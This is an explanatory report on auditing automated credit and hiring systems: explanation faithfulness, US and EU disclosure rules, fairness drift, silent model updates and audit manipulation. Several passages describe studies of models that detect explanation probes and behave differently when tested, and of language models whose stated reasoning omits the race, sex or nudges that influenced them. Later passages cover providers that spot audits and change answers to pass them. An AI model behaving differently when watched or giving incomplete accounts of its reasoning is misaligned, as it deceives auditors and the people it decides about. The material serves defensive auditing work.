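| Length of employment | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Level of debt | 24 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 62 | 66 | 74 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects payment history and length of employment, where she is 6 and 4 points behind. The second selects payment history and level of debt, where she is 9 and 2 points behind. Both lists are accurate, but they are based on different comparisons. The first list is more useful to someone who wants to get a loan next time, because the people who only just passed had more debt than she did. A faithfulness test has to use the same reference values as the explanation, or it will reject reasons that are accurate for the comparison they use.

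Developers can also deceive explanation tools deliberately, which is a more serious problem. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models that discriminated on real cases in ways the two tools could miss. Both tools learn about a model by sending it altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these copies. Their model used the protected attribute for real people but switched to a harmless rule for the copies, so the tools could report the harmless factor as the main reason. One test used the German Credit data and a model that discriminated by sex.

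An honest lender would have no reason to build such a model, so the attack matters mainly to auditors and regulators who do not trust the company they are examining. They can make the attack harder by changing only the cited factor in real applications and keeping the results plausible, because a detector would have trouble telling these altered copies from real applications. Auditors can also insist on testing the version in use, with access to its code.

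### Whether language models reveal the influence of race or sex

Early evidence suggested that an employer could miss bias in a language model by relying on its stated reasons for rejecting candidates. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues nudged models towards particular answers, for instance by making the first option correct in every worked example. They reviewed 426 explanations that supported the answers the nudge favoured, and only one mentioned the nudge.

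*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on hiring decisions. The models received CVs that signalled different races and sexes, along with realistic details such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer a candidate's background from details such as their college, and their written reasoning gave no sign that this had affected the result. Removing information about race and sex from the models' internal calculations reduced the differences to below 2.5%, which is good evidence that race and sex had caused them.

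*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unstated influences. Its program proposes a factor that might matter, adds it to some applications and removes it from others, and compares the decisions. It flags the factor if the decisions differ significantly and the model's reasoning does not cite it as a justification. Besides race and sex, the program found influences that the researchers had not specified in advance, including formal writing and fluency in Spanish. The tasks included loan approvals as well as hiring, so a lender could use the same procedure.

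Other studies show that sex influences models' decisions but do not test the reasons the models give. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test of ten models, seven of which were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. The bias stayed much the same when researchers changed the content of the CVs. If the models had justified those scores by citing only qualifications, the justifications would have been incomplete. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has models state their reasoning as a possible way to reduce bias. Even if this reduced bias, it would not show that the stated reasons were true.

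One fair reply to this evidence is that a stated reason can be true but incomplete. A model that rejects a candidate for lack of experience may have given a lot of weight to experience and a little to sex. Another is that some models may have no bias to reveal. In the experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, names associated with different races made no significant difference in any planned comparison, so leaving race out of an explanation would have been accurate.

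Both replies support testing the decisions before reading the reasons. Suppose a tester sends 500 pairs of identical CVs under men's and women's names, and the model recommends interviews for 54% of the men and 60% of the women. If the gap is larger than random variation can explain and none of the 1,000 explanations mentions sex, the explanations have left out a real influence. The tester may be unable to say which men lost an interview, because the model's answers can vary between runs. An explanation that did mention sex would be more faithful, but the employer would still have a discrimination problem.

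### What US lenders have to tell applicants

Under Regulation B, a US lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, the applicant is entitled to the principal reasons. These must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it seems odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice has to include it even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

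The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Such a notice could meet the legal requirement without being useful, because the applicant may not know whether the period was too short or what length would have been acceptable.

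For a time, the CFPB's guidance required more. In a 2023 circular, it gave the example of a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to describe the specific behaviour. The CFPB also warned lenders against choosing the closest item on a checklist if it did not reflect the real reason. A 2022 circular dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms.

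The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The official commentary still requires accurate reasons, so lenders with complex models are not exempt, but they have more room to argue about how specific the reasons must be. According to NCLC (2025), consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

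### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling and Article 86

In Europe, the main ruling came from a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a 2025 blog post, reports that her credit score was good. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not provided it.

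On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what such information must include (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling binds national courts that face the same question.

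A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access whenever trade secrets are involved. A lender that buys its scoring model should therefore make sure its contract lets it disclose the model's workings to a regulator.

It is risky for a lender to argue that the GDPR right, which applies to automated decisions, does not apply because its loan officer makes the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If officers confirm nearly every provisional refusal, the override records that the lender keeps for testing could be evidence against it.

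The AI Act covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Its *Article 86* (European Commission) lets a person obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so someone with a claim under the GDPR may have to use that law instead.

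An explanation of the AI's role in the loan system would have to distinguish the score from the income rule and the officer's review, so a list of SHAP values would not be enough.

Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not move this general date. However, the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponement to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant could argue that she already has the right to an explanation, because Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Both readings are plausible, so a cautious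 lender would prepare its explanations now.

Companies may also try to avoid the duty by arguing that their software only does preparatory work for a human assessment, which can exempt it from being classed as high-risk. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that people affected by such a system would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The argument is unlikely to work for a credit score, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk. It might work for a tool that only sorts a loan applicant's documents, even if the tool loses a payslip that would have secured the loan.

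## How test results go out of date after release

A test result describes a system and its applicants on the day of the test. A loan system may pass all its tests in January, but by June different people may be applying, the vendor may have replaced the scoring model, and a manager may have raised the threshold. These changes threaten fairness, provenance and explanations in different ways.

| Change | Fairness | Provenance | Explanation |
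|---|---|---|---|
| Different people apply | Approval rates can drift apart | Little effect | Comparisons with a "typical applicant" go out of date |
| The vendor updates the model | A gap can grow, shrink or move to another outcome | The same name may stand for a different model | Notices may cite factors that now count for little |
| Staff edit a threshold, rule or prompt | The impact ratio can change overnight | The old value is lost unless the system stored it | Advice such as "one missed payment fewer" may be wrong |
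| Applicants and officers adapt | People who know how to fill in the form gain an advantage | An officer's "confirmed" may mean only a click | Officers may stop reading the reasons |
| Decisions alter later data | A gap can widen itself | Training data need a link to the decisions behind them | A cited factor may partly result from an earlier refusal |

### Fairness drift with an unchanged model

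Suppose the loan system approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. If 75% of each group would repay, it approves 65% of each. Then a factory that employs many members of group B closes, and now only 50% of that group's applicants would repay. The system approves 50% of group B, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.77. Equal opportunity still holds, because the system approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group.

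*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that under this kind of change, some fairness measures stay the same for an unchanged model while others drift. The result assumes that the model's input data for good borrowers follows the same pattern as before. If the closure also left good borrowers with gaps in their employment, the model could stop satisfying equal opportunity too.

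Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied fairness drift in models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations performed at US veterans' hospitals in 2013, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The full dataset covered 1.74 million operations. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three models.

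The researchers also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever the predictions became less reliable overall. Recalibration returned the accuracy gap to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death, and made no difference for pneumonia. By another measure, the original pneumonia model became fairer, but only because its predicted risks grew less reliable for men. Recalibration improved the predictions more for men than for women, which reopened the gap on that measure. Men made up 91% of the cases, so an update that improves the overall figures may do little for women. The study was exploratory, and other racial groups were too small to compare with Black and white patients each quarter.

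Drift can also reduce unfairness. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies Cook County, Illinois, which revalues homes for property tax every three years. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that was 10% more expensive had an assessment about 4% lower relative to its price, so owners of cheap homes paid too much. The cheapest neighbourhoods then rose in price much faster than the most expensive ones, which removed nearly a fifth of the bias while the 2017 assessments were still in force.

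The county's new machine-learning system removed about half of the bias in Chicago in 2021 but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Part of the suburbs' bias had already gone, and prices had stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values were too high. A study of only one of these places could have mistaken the market's effects for the algorithm's. Liu's results are clearest for cheap and expensive homes and less precise for neighbourhoods' racial composition.

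Drift is sometimes small. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested a credit model partly under a simulated recession, and the racial gap in the model's approval rates stayed between about one and three percentage points.

### Silent changes in hosted models

A lender that uses a model hosted by a vendor may not know when the model changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founders differed only in their names, pronouns and universities. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

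Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. Facchini sent it identical prompts and found that its overall pattern of preferences had changed. The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names had disappeared. No single difference passed the strictest statistical test, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern rather than in any one preference. Elite education is not a protected attribute, but the same method works for attributes that are.

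Replacing a model can reduce bias in one outcome and increase it in another. Among the start-ups that DeepSeek's older model funded, founders from elite universities received about €30,000 more than others. With its successor, that difference fell to about €9,000, but the gap between the two groups' funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit that tracked only the amounts would have shown an improvement.

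Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model. In the two cases where a promise could be compared with practice, the provider had promised six months and gave three. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one that had been evaluated for safety. Providers can also change a model's behaviour through hidden instructions, safety filters or routing, without changing the model itself.

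Customers can look for such changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that queries a model every hour and checks whether its probabilities for possible next words have changed. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 hosted services, at an estimated cost of $0.14 a year. To avoid false alarms, it flagged only changes that were both large and unusual for that service.

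Some providers return only text and could save money by sending part of the traffic to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, then counts answers the advertised model would be unlikely to produce. Both methods can show that a model has changed but not whether it has become less fair, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the fairness tests.

### Simulating feedback loops with FairSense

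An applicant who is refused a loan may apply to several other lenders, and each new credit check can lower her credit score. If she returns a year later, the first lender's model may rate her lower partly because of its own refusal. A test on a single day cannot reveal this feedback loop.

She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, present a tool for simulating such loops before anyone builds the system. Their description of a system and its surroundings has five parts:

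- **The learned model** turns data about people into predictions.
- **The decision maker** turns predictions into decisions, such as approvals.
- **The environment** is the current state of the population, such as everyone's credit scores.
- **The shift function** takes the current state and a decision, and gives the probabilities of possible next states. For lending, it changes credit scores by random amounts whose distribution depends on what happened.
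- **The sampling function** picks the people whom the system sees next, since it never sees the whole population.

FairSense repeats this cycle for a set number of steps and records the results. Because the changes are random, it runs each configuration, or combination of design choices and assumptions, many times. It stops when

1.96 × s ÷ (average × √m) < 0.05

where m is the number of runs so far, and the average and standard deviation s refer to the chosen measure of long-term unfairness. If unfairness increased by 5 points on average with a standard deviation of 1 point, FairSense would need 62 runs. In the lending study, it needed only about nine per configuration.

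The two main measures of long-term unfairness are the average increase and the maximum increase in a gap from its starting value. Suppose the gap in approval rates over five steps is 2, 3, 5, 8 and 7 percentage points. The average increase is the mean gap minus the first gap, or 5 − 2 = 3 points. The maximum increase is the largest gap minus the first, or 8 − 2 = 6 points. A system that started with a gap of 20 points and kept it would score zero on both measures, so a lender would also need to test the starting gap.

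FairSense then uses a sensitivity analysis to estimate which choices and assumptions matter most. It fits a regression that predicts long-term unfairness from each of them and from each pair, and calculates how much of the variation each explains. To save time, it can simulate a subset of configurations that includes every pair of values at least once. For lending, this reduced the number of configurations from 768 to 33 and the time from 2.3 hours to six minutes. The regression explained 92% of the variation, compared with 97% for the full set.

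### What the three simulations found

| | Lending | Opioid risk scoring | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | White and Black applicants | Male and female patients | Police districts |
| Design choices varied | Lending policy; weight given to a default | Type of model; doctors' threshold | None |
| Assumptions varied | How credit scores change | How prescriptions and hospital visits change | How many crimes police discover, and where |
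| Configurations and runs | 768 and 6,844 | 168 and 1,780 | 105 and 2,304 |
| Average result | Gap in approvals grew by 3.2% | Gap in risk scores grew from 0.25% to 2.86% | Unevenness of policing grew from 0.74% to 21.5% |
| Largest influence | Lending policy (77% of variation) | Type of model (97%) | Discovery rate outside hotspots (69%) |

In the opioid study, patients who receive too little medicine may visit more doctors, which raises their risk scores. In policing, officers find more crime where the model sends them, and those findings lead the model to send them there again.

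Surprisingly, a lending policy that maximised the bank's profit led to less long-term unfairness than one that aimed for equal opportunity. This is probably because borrowers' credit scores fall more when they default than they rise when they repay, so approving risky applicants can lower their group's scores.

How far this applies depends on the assumed environment. The simulations added 8 to 20 points to an applicant's score for repaying and subtracted 16 to 40 for defaulting. For an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, a gain of 12 and a loss of 40 would lower the score by 3.6 points on average. A gain of 20 and a loss of 16 would raise it by 9.2, so the same loan would probably help her. Within the ranges tested, these assumptions explained only a few per cent of the variation, but a wider range could have made them more important. In the policing study, the researchers varied no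 design choices, so all the influences they found were assumptions about the environment.

Fairness and performance did not always conflict. One lending configuration achieved both good profit and a small gap in approvals, though narrowing the gap in credit scores reduced profit. In policing, fairer allocation meant discovering fewer incidents.

She and colleagues did not compare the simulations with real outcomes, which would be difficult and possibly unethical. They point out that the lending and policing results agree with earlier theoretical studies, but they also used those studies to design the simulated environments, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. FairSense seems most useful for deciding what to watch after release. If a conclusion depends on how much a refusal lowers credit scores, the lender should measure that and rerun the simulation with the real figure.

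### Monitoring when outcomes are late or missing

Many organisations collect little telemetry, so they may need to record more data before they can monitor their systems. A lender can track some measures immediately, such as each group's approval rate at every stage, the share of applicants with no credit file, how often officers override the model, how often notices cite each reason, and the share of decisions with complete records.

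Repayment takes longer to observe. A three-year loan can default within months, but nobody knows whether it will be fully repaid until the end of its term. If group B's loans are newer on average, fewer of them have had time to default, so the group will look safer than it is. The lender should compare loans at the same age, for example by the share in arrears six months after issue.

Refused applicants are a harder problem, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Everyone known to have repaid this lender was approved, so the approval rate among known good borrowers is 100% in every group, however unfair the system is. Suppose a lender approved 600 of a group's 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repaid. The true approval rate for good borrowers could be anywhere from 57%, if everyone refused would have repaid, to 100%, if none of them would have.

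Lenders often use reject inference, which uses the records of approved applicants to estimate how refused ones would have performed. Huang and colleagues warn that this can magnify past bias. If Black borrowers defaulted more often because lenders had charged them predatory prices, the method may wrongly rate refused Black applicants as even riskier. A model retrained on these estimates could keep refusing people who would have repaid.

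A more reliable method is to lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold. If 60 of 200 such loans defaulted, with an average loss of $3,000, the lender would lose $180,000, less whatever it earned on the other loans. The sample should also be small because defaults harm borrowers.

### Alarms that staff can trust

Monitoring repeats the same tests every week, so false alarms accumulate. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff who track ten measures would get about 26 a year and might start to ignore them.

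A common solution is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the amount by which a measure exceeds its normal range. Suppose a lender subtracts 6 points from each week's gap in approval rates, adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and sets the alarm at 10. Weekly gaps of 5, 7, 9, 10 and 11 points give totals of 0, 1, 4, 8 and 13, so the alarm sounds in the fifth week. A single week at 14 points would not set off the alarm, because it would raise the total from zero to only 8.

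A monitor that is slow to raise an alarm can also hide real problems. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tried a CUSUM monitor on 21 combinations of models and data.

- It flagged nine almost immediately, because their gaps were already above the limit of 0.1 at release.
- It flagged five others seven or eight steps into a simulated change.
- It never flagged the remaining seven, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13.

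A lender choosing an alarm level needs to know how long the monitor usually runs before a false alarm and how quickly it detects a real change. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing medical risk models, reports both. The lender can estimate these two figures by running the monitor on simulated data, with and without a change.

In the research that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, some measures of changing inputs gave early warnings, while others built up steadier evidence of lasting change. They also note that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue. One method in their review tries to trace the cause of a change, such as a data error or an ordinary seasonal shift. This could keep a lender from retraining its model when the fault was a broken credit feed.

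### Which changes should trigger new tests

Audit rules usually require audits on a fixed schedule, as in New York City, or when the system changes. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, along with continuous monitoring, but Liu notes that it doesn't specify which monitoring results should prompt a review. Liu argues that changes in the market should trigger audits instead, since fairness can change while the algorithm stays the same.

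Abraham and Bucknall propose new disclosures or evaluations when a model's capabilities change, when its behaviour drifts, or when someone changes a component. For the loan system, the main triggers might be:

| Trigger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or possibly changed scoring model | All fairness and explanation tests; replay of recent decisions |
| New threshold, income rule or prompt | Group comparison on recent applications; check of advice in notices |
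| Change in the credit data feed | Share of missing files by group; recovery of past decisions |
| Shift in who applies | Group comparison; check of "typical applicant" values |
| New screen or instructions for officers | Override rates; planted-error test |

A lender can run most of these tests before a planned change takes effect. It should still repeat every test at least once a year, because the triggers will miss some changes.

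The lender also has to decide in advance what to do if a test fails. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raises the question of when a change in fairness justifies pausing a medical tool. Pausing the scoring model would send every application to officers, who may be slower and no fairer. Returning to the previous version is often better, if the vendor still offers it.

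### When the operator knows about the test

Even a recent test may not represent ordinary use, because testers tend to complete every field and enter consistent details, whereas real applicants leave blanks and mistype their incomes. An operator that recognises a test can also treat it differently from a real application.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, repeated them, and deleted the advertisements that turned up. The regulators' searches would then have shown fewer scams than users were seeing.

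A dishonest provider may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot's team proved that the minimum is the amount by which the gap between the groups exceeds the limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If an audit sends 200 applications from each group and the gap is one percentage point over the limit, changing two answers could be enough. Cheating is easier when groups are small, because each answer has more effect on the group's rate.

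An operator can also tune a system to the metric without falsifying anything. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that knows the scoring rule and threshold and picks the most profitable behaviour that still passes. A lender could similarly meet an impact ratio by approving more people in group B for very small loans. To detect this, an auditor can add measures the lender does not know in advance, such as the average amount lent or the interest rate.

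*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that chooses the audit sample can make the sample look representative and pass the audit, even if its full data would fail. It recommends that auditors keep access to the full data where possible and use larger samples, which are harder to manipulate.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the sample instead. The provider commits to its answers for a large set of cases, and the auditor uses encryption to retrieve a random subset without revealing which cases it chose. The auditor also includes a few cases whose real answers it already knows, for instance from using the public service as an ordinary customer, so it can tell if the provider has changed any of those answers.

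To hide a gap of ten percentage points between two groups in an ordinary audit of 400 cases, half from each group, a provider must change at least 20 answers. With five check cases, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the auditor would catch the provider about 18% of the time. If the 400 cases were hidden among 2,000, the paper's formula gives about 310 changed answers and a 48% chance of detection. That many changes would let the provider pass 95% of the time, but an ordinary sampling calculation suggests that about 175 would be enough, which lowers the chance of detection to about 30%. In tests on real data, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance stayed very low where one group made up only 8% of the cases.

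The encryption takes less than four seconds per query, even with the largest database tested. Answering the extra cases and obtaining reliable check answers require more resources. For the loan system, the provider would also have to commit to the officers' decisions, so each extra case would take staff time.

The simplest alternative is to check an unannounced random sample of notices already sent, since the lender made those decisions without knowing which ones an auditor would choose. The auditor would need legal access to applicants' data and enough cases for a useful comparison, and staff would have to retrieve the records. The sample also cannot show what the lender would have decided if the same applicant had used another name. Secret paired tests with invented applicants could show that, but a lender with good fraud checks should reject those applications.
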